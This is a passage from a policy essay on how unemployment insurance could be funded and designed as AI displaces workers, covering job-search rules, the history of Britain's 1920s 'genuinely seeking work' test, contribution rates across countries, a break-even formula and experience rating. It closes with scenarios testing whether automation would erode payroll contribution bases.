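That theory concerns a shortage of jobs across the economy. With American unemployment at 4.0%, Marek faces a shortage of translation jobs specifically, and he would displace hardly anyone by applying for work in a field with unfilled vacancies. Search conditions could still be useful if they push him to look for work in such a field or train for it.

Simple advice can help jobseekers widen their search. In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller describe an experiment they ran with about 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh. The half who used a website that suggested occupations related to their own looked at a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly.

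If every translator is advised to move into the same occupation, they will compete with each other for jobs there. Steffen Altmann and colleagues found this kind of competition in a large Danish trial, *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022). Where fewer than half of jobseekers got online advice, it raised their hours and earnings by around 9% over the following year. Where more of them got it, they competed for the same vacancies and much of the gain disappeared. A wave of AI layoffs would send many similar people to the employment office at once, so advice would have to spread them across several occupations.

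Training takes longer to pay off. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance went to lenient investigators with those assigned strict ones. Workers who got the aid, which included training, earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, even after giving up about $10,000 in income while they trained. By the end of the decade, they no longer earned more per year. The total return was large for a programme with a poor reputation, but it depended on employers wanting the new skills, and a course chosen in 2026 may prepare someone for work that AI can do by 2028.

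Governments are already moving partly in this direction. The OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026) describes public employment services matching their training to forecasts of the skills employers will need. Australia decided in 2024 to replace a system it judged too bureaucratic and focused on compliance. In the United States, Wyden's Senate bill would add a pilot scholarship programme to its transition wages.

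A designer could tie job-search conditions to the state of the claimant's occupation. If openings per jobseeker fell below a published level, claimants would have to make fewer applications but look in other fields from the first week, and an approved course would count as full compliance. Officials would need only vacancy and claims data, and nobody would have to show that AI caused the decline. However, some people would enrol in courses to avoid looking for work, as a few do under any rule that accepts training.

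### Britain's "genuinely seeking work" test

Britain's scheme demanded proof of job search in the 1920s, when there were few jobs to find. In 1921 Parliament required people to prove that they were genuinely seeking work if they drew more benefit than their contributions had earned. In 1924 a Labour government, divided over means-testing, extended the requirement to all claimants as a compromise.

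Signing the register at the labour exchange was no longer enough. Claimants had to describe where they had looked for work, and many walked from one works to the next asking for jobs they knew didn't exist, just to have names to give. The umpire, who settled disputed claims, held that the claimant's state of mind was the main thing to establish. That gave officials wide discretion, and two people with the same search record could get different decisions.

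By 1930 officials had turned down nearly three million claims on this ground, according to Alan Deacon's *In Search of the Scrounger* (1976). That total counts some people several times, but it is still very large for a decade when more than a million people were usually out of work.

Steering people into other occupations also went badly. Officials pressed unemployed women from mills and factories to enter domestic service and could stop their benefit if they refused. The insurance scheme did not cover domestic servants, so a woman who gave in lost her insurance as well as her trade. A modern scheme could repeat this mistake by pushing displaced office workers into uninsured gig work.

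The test ended in March 1930. From then on, the exchange had to show that a claimant had turned down a suitable job or ignored written instructions for finding one. Claims rose quickly, but unemployment among insured workers also rose from about 10% in 1929 to 16% in 1930, so nobody can say how much of the increase in claims came from dropping the test. The new rule was fairer to claimants but weaker in a slump, because an exchange with no vacancies had no jobs to offer and so could not show that a claimant had refused one.

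### Letting unions supervise the search

A union may know better than a government office whether there are still realistic openings for a translator. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that American unions and other certified worker organisations run their own unemployment funds alongside the state funds. Workers who chose one would get their benefit, job matching and retraining from it. The funds would be financed by payroll contributions from employers and workers and by federal subsidies, and could charge extra for additional services. The proposal is also meant to rebuild the unions, which now represent about one American worker in ten.

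Several European countries have long had similar arrangements. Danish unemployment funds, many linked to unions, check whether their members are available for work. The OECD reports that a reform starting in 2026 gives the funds more freedom to provide employment services themselves.

The main difficulty with union funds is how they would be financed. Under Hertel-Fernandez's plan, the state would transfer enough to cover the benefits of anyone who chose a union fund. The fund would therefore lose nothing when a member stayed on benefit longer than necessary, and a union that recruits through its fund has a reason to be lenient. The union may also be slow to tell members to leave the occupation it organises. Workers like the junior programmer often have no union to turn to.

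Britain's National Insurance Act of 1911 addressed the first of these problems. It let unions pay benefit to their own members and recover the state's share, up to three quarters of what they paid out. Unions covered the rest from their own funds, so they had a reason to find their members work.

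## Choosing who pays and calculating the rate

The 1911 rule for unions is a small example of how the choice of who pays changes behaviour. Rich countries now make that choice very differently. The table gives contribution rates as a share of liable pay (pay up to the ceiling). The German figures come from Handwerkskammer Konstanz's *Neue Rechengrößen (West) in der Sozialversicherung 2026* (2025), and the Estonian rates from Daily Baltic's *Government keeps unemployment insurance rates unchanged through 2030* (2026). The Canadian figures come from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Canada Employment Insurance Commission sets the 2026 Employment Insurance premium rate* (2025) and Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Decreases Employment Insurance Rates for 2026* (2025).

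| | Worker pays | Employer pays | Yearly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2026 | 1.3% | 1.3% | €101,400 |
| Switzerland, 2025 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 148,200 francs |
| Estonia, 2026 | 1.6% | 0.8% | None |
| Canada, 2026 | 1.63% | 2.28% | C$68,900 |
| Spain, 2025 | 1.55% | 5.5% | €58,914 |
| France, 2025 | Nothing | 4% | €188,400 |
| Italy, 2025 | Nothing | 1.61% | None |
| United States | Nothing in 47 states | Depends on the employer and the state | $7,000 or more, depending on the state |

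The Spanish and Italian rates are for permanent staff, and both countries charge more for temporary contracts. France also gives its fund a share of a general social tax on income. In the United States, only Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania charge workers as well as employers, according to Vroman, Maag and colleagues' *A Comparative Analysis of Unemployment Insurance Financing Methods* (2017), a guide for state officials.

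According to Unédic, Belgium, Britain, Ireland, Norway and Portugal collect a general social security contribution and mostly don't reserve any of it for unemployment. Unemployment benefits there can't run out of money unless the rest of social security does too, but it is hard to see what the insurance costs.

In Denmark, Sweden and Finland, workers choose whether to join an unemployment fund. Danish members pay a fee, and the state covers much of the remaining cost. In Sweden and Finland, fund members get a benefit based on their previous pay, and people outside the funds get a basic flat benefit. Employers' contributions and taxes cover most of the cost in both countries.

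Voluntary membership attracts people who expect to need it. Landais, Nekoei and colleagues found in *Risk-Based Selection in Unemployment Insurance* (2021) that Swedish workers who bought extra cover had more than twice the unemployment risk of those who didn't, though they attributed most of the gap to the cover's effect on behaviour. Sweden also tried charging by risk. It raised members' fees sharply in 2007, then tied them to unemployment among each fund's members, and nearly half a million people left.

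Australia and New Zealand fund means-tested unemployment assistance from general taxes rather than contributions. New Zealand's government proposed an insurance scheme in 2022, to which workers and employers would each contribute about 1.39% of pay, but shelved it a year later.

These sums are modest relative to a whole economy. Unemployment-related benefits were 1.1% of GDP across the European Union in 2024 and 1.8% in France, the highest share, according to Drees' *Le risque emploi en Europe* (2025). If pay makes up about half of GDP, these benefits equal about 2.2% of pay across the EU and 3.6% in France.

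### Who bears the cost in the end

The law sets who pays a contribution, but a change in wages can shift the cost to someone else. Suppose the scheme charges Ines's employer the whole 16 a week. The employer cares about her total cost and Ines cares about her take-home pay, so how they share the 16 depends on which side responds more to a change in price.

If employers want 0.8% less labour when it costs 1% more, and workers offer 0.2% less when their pay falls by 1%, workers bear 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, of the charge. Ines's wage settles at about 787, and she costs the company about 803. If Ines legally owed the 16 instead, her stated wage would settle at about 803 and she would still take home 787.

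The evidence only sometimes fits this theory. Jonathan Gruber, in *The Incidence of Payroll Taxation* (1997), studied a large cut in Chilean payroll taxes and found that wages rose by the full amount, with no effect on employment. Sweden later cut the employer's payroll tax on young workers from 31% to 15%. In *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019), Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that young workers' take-home pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers, but that employers hired more young people.

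One explanation is that workers accept lower wages in exchange for a contribution that entitles them to benefits. Antoine Bozio, Thomas Breda and Julien Grenet tested this on French reforms in *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Payroll Taxes?* (2019). Workers bore the contributions that earned them larger pensions, while employers bore those with no such link. When unemployment benefits are earnings-related, contributions are linked fairly closely to benefits, so workers probably bear much of the cost whichever side the law charges. Choosing an employer-only contribution to make companies pay for automation would therefore be a mistake.

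AI could shift more of the charge onto workers, because employers respond more to the price of labour when software can do the same job. If a 1% rise in labour costs led employers to want 3.8% less labour, workers would bear 95% of the charge through lower wages. Where a minimum wage or a pay agreement prevents wages from falling, some workers would lose their jobs instead.

### The break-even rate

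The break-even rate is the contribution rate at which a fund's income equals its spending on benefits. Vroman and colleagues explain that insurers calculate a basic premium by multiplying the average claim size by how often people claim, and the same approach works here.

Let *u* be the unemployment rate, *c* the share of the unemployed who receive benefit, and *b* the average benefit as a fraction of average liable pay. (In the 1911 calculation, *c* stood for the contribution.) If average liable pay is *w*, the people in work pay in *t × w × (1 − u)* at a contribution rate of *t*. The fund pays out *b × w × c × u*. Setting the two equal, *w* cancels:

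*t = b × c × u / (1 − u)*

Because *w* cancels, a general pay cut doesn't change the rate a fund needs, provided benefits fall as well. That condition is often not fully met, because people already drawing benefits usually keep the amount based on their old wage.

With *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.4, the fund needs 1.05% of pay when unemployment is 5%, 2.2% when it is 10%, and 5% when it is 20%. The rate more than doubles each time unemployment doubles because there are twice as many recipients and fewer workers contributing.

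Solving the same equation for *u* gives the balancing point, the number at the centre of a British argument over the fund's debts in 1930:

*u\* = t / (t + b × c)*

At a rate of 2%, this fund balances with 9.1% unemployment. Both results depend heavily on how many of the unemployed draw benefit. The table keeps *b* at 0.5:

| Share of unemployed who draw benefit | Rate needed at 5% unemployment | At 10% | At 20% | Balancing point at a 2% rate |
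|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.74% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 1.05% | 2.2% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 3.8% |

The top row is close to American coverage in 2019, and the bottom row matches Ines's scheme, which has 25 workers per recipient. A fund can look robust only because it turns most unemployed people away. Covering new groups or paying benefits for longer makes the scheme more useful, but doing so without raising the rate lowers the balancing point.

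Take-up also changes during a wave of layoffs. Suppose unemployment is 4% and 40% of the unemployed draw benefits, so the fund needs 0.83% of pay. Then AI puts another 4% of the workforce out of work, mostly people with long contribution records, and 80% of them claim. Overall take-up rises to 60% and the fund needs 2.6% of pay. The required rate triples when unemployment doubles, so a forecast that held take-up constant would be badly wrong in the first year.

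German data show how well the formula works on a real fund. The federal employment agency's *Finanzentwicklung in der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026) reports 33.44 million contributors in 2025, who paid an average of €1,170 each. At the contribution rate of 2.6%, that implies average pay subject to contributions of €45,000. The agency spent €26.47 billion on ordinary unemployment benefit for an average of 999,000 recipients, or about €26,500 each, which is 0.59 of that average pay (*b*). There were 0.03 recipients per contributor, and multiplying this by *b* gives a break-even rate of 1.76%.

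Yet the agency charged 2.6% and still ran a deficit of €4.2 billion. Ordinary benefit was only about half of its spending, and much of the rest went on training, job placement and administration. It would have needed a rate of about 2.9% to break even. A designer who sets a rate with the simple formula therefore has to add the cost of anything else the fund is meant to cover.

The agency had budgeted for 852,000 recipients, so its one-year forecast was 15% too low. Its shortfall may reach €9.0 billion in 2026, and it expects another of €8.2 billion in 2027, according to Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *BA-Haushalt 2027* (2026). Covering those shortfalls through contributions would take a rate of a little over 3%. The agency's board supports the government's aim of keeping the rate stable, and federal loans will cover the shortfalls.

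Canada tries to avoid sudden increases by looking further ahead. The law requires an actuary to forecast the rate that would balance the account over seven years, according to the Canada Employment Insurance Commission's *Summary of the 2026 Actuarial Report on the Employment Insurance Premium Rate*. That rate would also clear any surplus or debt built up since 2009, according to the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Employment Insurance in Canada*.

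Suppose *b* is 0.5, *c* is 0.4, and a fund expects five years of 5% unemployment and two of 10%. It can charge a steady 1.37% instead of raising the rate from 1.05% to 2.2% in the bad years, when a higher charge on jobs would do the most harm. But if unemployment stays at 10%, that steady rate covers only 62% of the cost of benefits. Canadian law also normally limits the yearly change in the worker's rate to 0.05 percentage points, with the employer's rate moving 1.4 times as far. At that speed, raising the combined rate by one point would take more than eight years. Keeping rates this steady is sensible in an ordinary recession but risky if AI raises unemployment permanently.

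Estonia's unemployment insurance fund proposed lower contribution rates from 2028, but the government followed a finance ministry proposal and kept them at 2.4% until 2030, Daily Baltic reports. Contributions are forecast to grow by about 4.5% a year, from €366.5 million in 2027 to €418.7 million in 2030. That growth depends on insured workers' total pay continuing to rise.

### Ceilings and the American charge per head

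Many schemes that set a ceiling on contributions also cap the benefit, because charging a director on her whole salary while insuring only part of it would be hard to defend. The contribution is a fixed sum for salaries above the ceiling. In 2026, a Canadian worker pays at most C$1,123 and the employer at most C$1,572, whether the salary is C$70,000 or C$700,000.

The height of the ceiling therefore determines whether a contribution behaves like a charge on pay or a charge on jobs. Canada's ceiling is near the average full-year wage, and Germany's is well above it. American federal law requires states to tax at least the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly earnings, a minimum unchanged since 1983. By the Social Security Administration's index, that minimum fell from about 46% of the average wage in 1983 to 10% in 2024.

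At a rate of 3%, an employer in a state with a $7,000 taxable wage base pays $210 a year for a cleaner earning $20,000 and the same for a lawyer earning $200,000, which is about 1% of the cleaner's pay and 0.1% of the lawyer's. Nearly everyone in steady work earns more than $7,000, so the tax is close to a fixed charge per worker, like the flat contribution of 1911.

It also penalises turnover, much as the 1911 daily rates did. An employer that keeps one person in a $28,000 job all year pays $210. If four people hold the job in turn for three months each, every one earns $7,000 and the employer pays $840.

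A fund with a low ceiling can still raise enough money by charging a higher rate. If a ceiling of 7,000 a year applied to workers on Ines's wage, their liable pay would average 135 a week, and a benefit of 400 would be nearly three times that. At 5% unemployment and 40% take-up, the formula gives a rate of 6.3% instead of 1.05%. Either rate raises about 438 a year per worker.

If the ceiling on taxable pay stays fixed while wages and benefits grow, the contribution rate has to rise. With pay and benefits growing by 4% a year for ten years, the required rate goes from 6.3% to 9.3%, and legislators have to keep voting for increases. Vroman and colleagues found that states whose taxable base rises automatically with average wages, 19 of them at the time, had been much more successful at keeping their funds solvent. They also found that changing the base had raised revenue far more effectively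 than changing the maximum rate. Later reformers have therefore focused on the ceiling, but even with a higher ceiling, contributions are levied only on pay.

### Charging the employers who dismiss people

Most countries charge employers the same rate whether or not they dismiss anyone. The United States uses experience rating. Wisconsin adapted it in the 1930s from accident insurance, which charged employers more if they had more injuries. *Creating a More Dynamic Unemployment Insurance System* (Darling, 2024) explains the original reasoning that firms would lay off fewer workers if they had to meet the cost.

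State formulas differ, but in a simplified version, every employer pays 1% of its payroll for costs that the scheme can't assign to a particular firm, such as benefits for people whose employer has closed. Each firm also repays the benefits its own former workers draw, with the cost spread over three years of its payroll.

Ines's company has 100 claims handlers on 800 a week, and dismisses 20 of them after installing software. Ten find work after ten weeks and draw 3,600 each, while the other ten draw the full 10,400, so the fund pays out 140,000. The remaining 80 staff earn just under 10 million over three years, and an extra contribution of 1.4% of their pay over that time repays the fund. This brings the company's rate to 2.4%, against 1% for a competitor that dismissed nobody, whereas a flat rate would have charged both 2%.

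The case for experience rating is easiest to see in a system without it. Canada has never applied it to employers, according to a review by SRDC, a Canadian research organisation. In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, five people in Canada buy a fishing boat that can support them for only ten weeks a year. They catch $40,000 worth of fish, report wages of $800 a week each, and then draw 60% of that for the other forty weeks. Benefits add $96,000, so each of them receives $27,200 for ten weeks of work, while other employers and workers pay to keep an uneconomic business going.

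American evidence suggests that the effect is large for temporary layoffs. *On Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance* (Topel, 1983) estimated that about 30% of temporary-layoff unemployment existed because employers did not bear the full cost of the benefit. With automation, however, each dismissal in the example costs the company 7,000 in extra contributions but saves it 41,600 a year in wages. A charge of that size might make a company delay a doubtful project or retrain a few people, but it is unlikely to stop the company from adopting software that works.

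Darling argues that the United States should stop requiring experience rating. One objection to experience rating is that a firm that will have to pay for dismissing people becomes more careful about hiring them, particularly beginners, whom it can't easily judge. Employers also have a reason to contest claims or to tell departing staff little about their rights. The credit bureau Equifax says it handles nearly a quarter of all American unemployment claims on employers' behalf. Other employers use contractors, for whom they owe nothing.

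Economists have studied how unemployment benefits affect workers but have usually neglected how the payroll tax that funds them affects employers, as Johnston notes in a review. His own study of Florida firms, *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand* (2021), found that increases in a firm's tax rate substantially reduced its hiring but didn't affect wages or layoffs. *The Effects of the Unemployment Insurance Payroll Tax on Wages, Employment, Claims, and Denials* (2000), by Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer, examined Washington State's adoption of experience rating in the 1980s. Claims fell, but the state also denied more of them. Workers seemed to bear most of the average tax in their industry, but a firm could pass on to its workers much less of any extra tax that its competitors didn't pay.

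Experience rating is one of the few forms of contribution that employers really do pay themselves, and for the same reason it discourages them from hiring. That is a serious drawback in a labour market where AI already seems to be reducing openings for young workers.

France has tried a narrower version in seven sectors. Under rates in force from May 2025, firms in these sectors with at least 11 employees pay between 2.95% and 5%, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The rate depends on how a firm's departures compare with its sector's median. This is fair to the hotels and restaurants covered, which can't avoid some turnover, but it would miss automation that cuts jobs across a whole sector. If France extended the system to insurers and every insurer dismissed a fifth of its staff, each would be at the median and none would pay more.

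The American method has a worse problem when a company automates once and keeps hardly anyone. Suppose better software lets Ines's company dismiss 90 of its 100 claims handlers, half of whom find work after ten weeks. The fund pays out 630,000. The ten remaining staff earn 1.25 million over three years, so recovering the money in that time would take an extra contribution equal to 50% of their pay.

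States set maximum rates well below that. With a maximum of 6%, of which 1 percentage point covers shared costs, the fund recovers 62,400 in three years, about a tenth of what it paid. If the rate applied only to the first 7,000 of each person's pay, the fund would recover 10,500. Other employers would cover the rest, as they already do to some extent. GAO's *States’ Tax Financing Systems Allow Costs to Be Shared among Industries* (2006) looked at how state rules limit experience rating. Removing the maximum wouldn't help much, because the company could then avoid a very high rate by replacing its last ten employees with contractors.

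Some economists have proposed rating firms on changes in their employment or payroll instead of on claims. In *Alternative Methods of Experience Rating*, Miller and Pavosevich propose methods that would charge growing firms less. This approach would raise the rate of a company that automated by not replacing workers who left, a job reduction that ordinary experience rating ignores. But it would also raise the rate of a firm that shrank because it lost customers, and in either case the higher rate would apply to a smaller payroll. Vroman and colleagues tested four alternatives, including measures of employment and payroll growth, and judged none better than current methods.

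The scheme could instead bill the company when it dismisses people. American non-profits can already reimburse the state for their former workers' benefits instead of paying the tax. Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole set out the theory in *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection* (2008). In their simplest case, a firm pays a layoff tax equal to the benefit. Ines's company would owe 7,000 for each person, or 630,000 in all, however few staff it kept. For large, profitable firms, this would recover the cost of automation better than a rate on the remaining payroll. It would still discourage some hiring and recover little from a firm that went bankrupt.

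Neither method charges the right company if Ines lost her job because of a rival's software. Both would charge her employer, which lost customers and had to dismiss people. The rival might have dismissed nobody, and if it had run on software from the start, it would have almost no payroll on which to charge contributions, whatever the rate.

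## Testing the contribution base against automation

If many companies came to look like that rival, a scheme that charges only on pay would seem bound to run out of money. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) make the usual argument that payroll taxes apply only to human labour, so displacement cuts revenue just as more people need benefits and retraining. OpenAI made a similar point in a policy paper, warning that a shift from wages to profits "could erode the tax base that funds core programs" such as Social Security, the American state pension, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*.

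The argument combines several claims, and one can be true when another is false. For example, profits can rise as a share of income while total pay still grows, and a fund can lose a quarter of its contribution base without anyone losing a job.

### Four numbers behind the fund's income

A fund's contributions in a year equal

*t × k × s × Y*

Here *Y* is national income, *s* is the labour share, *k* is the share of pay on which contributions are due, and *t* is the contribution rate. If national income is 1,000, the labour share is 60%, *k* is 0.8 and the rate is 2%, the wage bill is 600, contributions are due on 480 of it, and the fund collects 9.6.

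In practice *k* can be far below 0.8. Raderman (2026), in *Back to the base-ics*, reports that American states that raise their ceilings automatically with wages tax about half of all wages. The other states tax only around 20%, down from 30% in 2000. Their share fell because they didn't raise their ceilings enough to keep up with wages, and it fell before AI had much effect.

If income grows by a fraction *g* and the liable fraction of labour income, *k*, stays the same, liable pay shrinks only when the labour share drops from *s* to below *s / (1 + g)*. After 12% growth, the labour share could fall from 60% to 53.6% before liable pay shrank.

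*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, does a similar calculation for all federal revenue and finds that the labour share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year before revenue fell. A payroll fund would lose income sooner because it has no other taxes to offset the loss. ITIF's figures imply growth of about 4% a year, and at that rate liable pay starts to shrink once the labour share falls below about 55%. That growth includes inflation. If real growth is 2%, the threshold is about 56%, which is the better figure for a fund whose benefits keep up with prices.

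In theory, pay can also rise while the labour share falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds two thresholds for how easily firms can substitute AI for workers. Above the lower one, the labour share falls. Wages fall only above the higher one, so between the two, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation in the United States would likewise lower the labour share further and raise average wages, though pay could still fall in some sectors.

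### Why the wage level cancels out

Average liable pay cancels out of the break-even formula as long as benefits follow pay. If *R* is the number of recipients per contributor, and *b* is again the average benefit as a fraction of average liable pay, the formula shortens to

*t = b × R*

Average liable pay is *k × s × Y* divided by the number of contributors, so when it cancels, national income (*Y*), the labour share (*s*) and the liable share of pay (*k*) cancel too. Solvency then depends on the number of recipients per contributor. With *b* at 0.5, unemployment at 5% and 40% of the unemployed drawing benefit, there is one recipient for every 47.5 contributors, and the fund needs contributions of 1.05% of liable pay.

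If wages fall, the contribution rate can stay the same only if benefits fall too and contributions are a percentage of pay. The table shows what happens under other rules if unemployment stays at 5% and all wages change by 10%.

| Rules | Charge needed now | If wages fall by 10% | If wages rise by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage contribution, benefit follows current pay | 1.05% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
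| Benefit fixed in real terms | 1.05% | 1.17% | 0.96% |
| Benefit based on former pay | 1.05% | 1.17% at first | 0.96% at first |
| Flat contribution, benefit follows pay (Ines's wage) | 8.42 a week | 7.58 a week | 9.26 a week |
| Ceiling of 7,000 a year, benefit follows pay (Ines's wage) | 6.3% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Fund also pays pensions that cost 10% of pay and are fixed in real terms | 11.05% | 12.2% | 10.1% |

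A benefit fixed in real terms costs the same when wages fall, so contributions from a smaller payroll have to cover it. When wages rise, the benefit becomes easier to fund, but claimants fall further behind people in work.

Benefits based on former pay cause only a temporary problem. American states typically base a claim on wages from the first four of the last five completed quarters, so benefits trail wages by roughly a year. After a single wage cut, the extra cost disappears once new claims have replaced the old ones. If wages fell by 5% every year, the fund would need about 1.11% instead of 1.05% for as long as the decline lasted.

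A fund with a flat contribution or a very low ceiling has the opposite problem. SIEPR's *Unemployment during the pandemic*, a 2020 brief from a Stanford research institute, cites California, which taxed the first $7,000 of a worker's pay but insured up to $47,000. A worker earning $40,000 could draw five times the benefit of one earning $8,000, for the same tax. Falling wages would help such a fund as long as people still earned more than the ceiling, while an AI boom that raised wages would hurt it.

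A fund that also pays pensions is the most exposed to a shrinking base, because pensions depend on past work and the number of retired people. American Social Security, for example, sets new pensions in line with wages but then raises them only with prices (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). If pensions cost 10% of liable pay and the base shrank by 16%, the same pensions would cost 11.9% of the smaller base, even if nobody claimed unemployment benefit. OpenAI's warning about Social Security is therefore stronger than the same warning would be for unemployment insurance.

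### Growth with steady employment

The next three cases start from national income of 1,000, a labour share of 60%, a *k* of 0.8 and 5% unemployment, with *b* at 0.5 and 40% of the unemployed drawing benefit.

Suppose AI raises national income by 12% and lowers the labour share to 55.5%, while unemployment stays at 5%. The wage bill grows 3.6%, from 600 to 622. Benefits grow with wages, so the required rate stays at 1.05%.

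In a model of the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), automation reduces labour's share of income but increases receipts from taxes on labour. In the main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. Using a machine initially saves 20% of a task's cost. Firms compete to expand at these lower costs, but the number of workers is fixed, so wages rise. Wages, total pay and receipts from taxes on labour all rise by 2.8%. Output grows by 12% and income from capital by 23%, so labour's share falls by about 4.5 percentage points.

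This shows that the contribution base can grow even as the labour share falls. But the model assumes that everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work, so it leaves out the unemployment that the fund would have to cover. It also assumes that investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return. When Bastani and colleagues hold the amount of capital fixed instead, wages fall.

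### Growth with mass unemployment

Now suppose income again grows by 12%, but the labour share falls to 45% and unemployment reaches 15%. The wage bill falls 16%, from 600 to 504. There is one recipient for every 14 contributors, and the required rate rises to 3.5%.

Average pay falls by only 6%, because fewer workers share the smaller wage bill. If benefits are based on claimants' previous, higher wages, the average benefit is 53% of current pay instead of 50%, and the required rate is about 3.8%.

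Even here, the shrinking base causes little of the funding gap. At the old rate of 1.05%, contributions fall from 5.1 to 4.2, while spending on benefits rises from 5.1 to 14.2. Lost contributions account for 0.8 of the gap of 10, and extra claims account for the rest. If the wage bill had fallen by 16% but unemployment had stayed at 5%, the old rate would have been enough.

A scenario from Dynan and colleagues illustrates the same point with a much larger fall in the labour share. In it, AI makes the American economy 35% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be, and owners of capital get the entire gain. Unemployment ends up 2 percentage points higher, and another 4% of adults leave the labour force. If a similar shock hit the economy in these examples, with 6% fewer people in work and no change in average pay, the labour share would fall from 60% to about 42%. Yet with unemployment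 at 7%, the fund would need only 1.5% of pay, partly because people who had given up looking for work could not claim.

A rate of 3.5% is within the range that countries already charge. French employers pay 4%, and Spanish employers and workers together pay about 7%. But raising the rate could destroy more jobs. SIEPR cites research in which a 1% rise in labour costs from unemployment tax reduced employment by 2%. If wages can't fall, and employers therefore bear the whole increase and cut jobs in the same proportion, each rise in the rate would add claimants, whose benefits would require another rise. The fund would eventually balance at a rate of about 6%, with unemployment at about 23%.

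That estimate comes from firms whose own tax changed, so it probably overstates the effect of an increase that also hits their competitors. Workers may also accept lower pay, which would limit job losses. But software could make employers respond more strongly. If a 1% rise in labour costs reduced employment by 3.8%, no contribution rate would balance the fund. Raising the rate would narrow the gap at first, but before the gap closed, further increases would lose the fund more money through job losses than they raised from the remaining jobs. A payroll-funded scheme could therefore fail while most people still had jobs, if wages were rigid and machines were close substitutes for workers.

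### Pay that escapes the charge

In the third case, national income, the labour share and employment don't change, but *k* falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Liable pay falls from 480 to 360, so the fund loses a quarter of its base.

This could happen if companies replace employees with contractors. Equitable Growth notes that American state schemes exclude independent contractors. Suppose 80 of every 100 workers are insured and 20 of those 80 become contractors on the same pay. If the 20 were as likely as other insured workers to lose their jobs, contributions and claims both fall by a quarter, and the rate stays at 1.05%. If the 20 rarely claimed, claims stay about the same and the rate has to rise to 1.4%. In the first case the fund still balances, but a contractor who loses all her work gets nothing from it.

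Official statistics may record this shift as a fall in the labour share. National accounts treat self-employed earnings as a mix of pay and profit, while Bastani and colleagues count them entirely as capital income. The fund loses the same contributions however these earnings are classified.

Pay can also move above the ceiling. For example, an office in a country with a ceiling of 1,000 a week has ten employees. Eight earn 750 a week and two earn 2,000, so 8,000 of the total 10,000 is liable for contributions. AI then makes the two senior people more valuable and the other eight easier to replace, so the company pays the two 3,000 each and the eight 500 each. Total pay is still 10,000, but only 6,000 of it is liable.

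The fund can cope with this too, because half of 500 is a smaller benefit than half of 750. The eight lower-paid workers bear the loss twice, first in their wages and then in their benefits if they lose their jobs. (If the senior staff had got their rise without a pay cut for anyone else, *k* would still have fallen, but the base would have stayed at 8,000.)

Dynan and colleagues describe a national version of this, in which all the extra income from AI goes to the best-paid fifth of Americans. Compared with evenly shared growth, payroll tax brings in less because more earnings are above the Social Security ceiling. Income tax brings in more because its rates rise with income, and federal debt ends up lower. Such growth can therefore improve a government's finances while leaving its payroll funds with less money.

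### Almost no paid work

As unemployment approaches 100%, the number of recipients per contributor grows without limit, and so does the required contribution rate. If 40% of the unemployed are still drawing benefits, the fund needs 20% of pay when unemployment is 50% and 80% when it is 80%. Above 83% unemployment, the required contributions would exceed total pay.

The scheme would stop making sense at about 71% unemployment, because contributions would then take half of a worker's pay, leaving her with no more than a claimant on a 50% replacement rate. If everyone without work drew benefit, this would happen at 50% unemployment.

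A time limit on benefits would stop the fund from reaching these rates, because most people would use up their benefit and few would find enough work to qualify again. The fund could then balance its budget, but only because it would insure very few people.

In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) examine full displacement of human workers under two assumptions about who gains. If a few companies control the AI, most of the former wages become profit. If AI sells for close to its running cost, competition drives prices down and leaves little profit to tax. The difference matters a great deal to a finance ministry, but a payroll fund collects nothing in either case because no wages remain.

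A payroll-funded scheme could survive even if the labour share tended towards zero. In one outcome of the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), this happens because automation advances so quickly, yet wages settle at a fixed level. People still work, but their total pay stops growing as the rest of the economy expands. The fund would keep collecting contributions and could pay benefits linked to wages at an unchanged rate, but both claimants and contributors would become very poor relative to national income.

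### The claim, premise by premise

The claim that automation destroys the contribution base has five steps: (1) the labour share falls; (2) the wage bill shrinks because income doesn't grow enough to make up for that fall; (3) liable pay shrinks as a result; (4) the fund then needs a higher contribution rate; and (5) no workable rate is high enough.

| Premise | Steady employment | Mass unemployment | Pay escapes the charge | Almost no paid work |
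|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labour share falls | Yes, to 55.5% | Yes, to 45% | No | Yes |
| The wage bill shrinks | No, it grows by 3.6% | Yes, by 16% | No | Yes |
| Liable pay shrinks | No | Yes, by 16% | Yes, by 25% | Yes |
| The fund needs a higher rate | No | Yes, 3.5% to 3.8% | Only if claims don't fall too | Yes |
| No workable rate is high enough | No | Only if higher rates destroy many more jobs | No | Yes |

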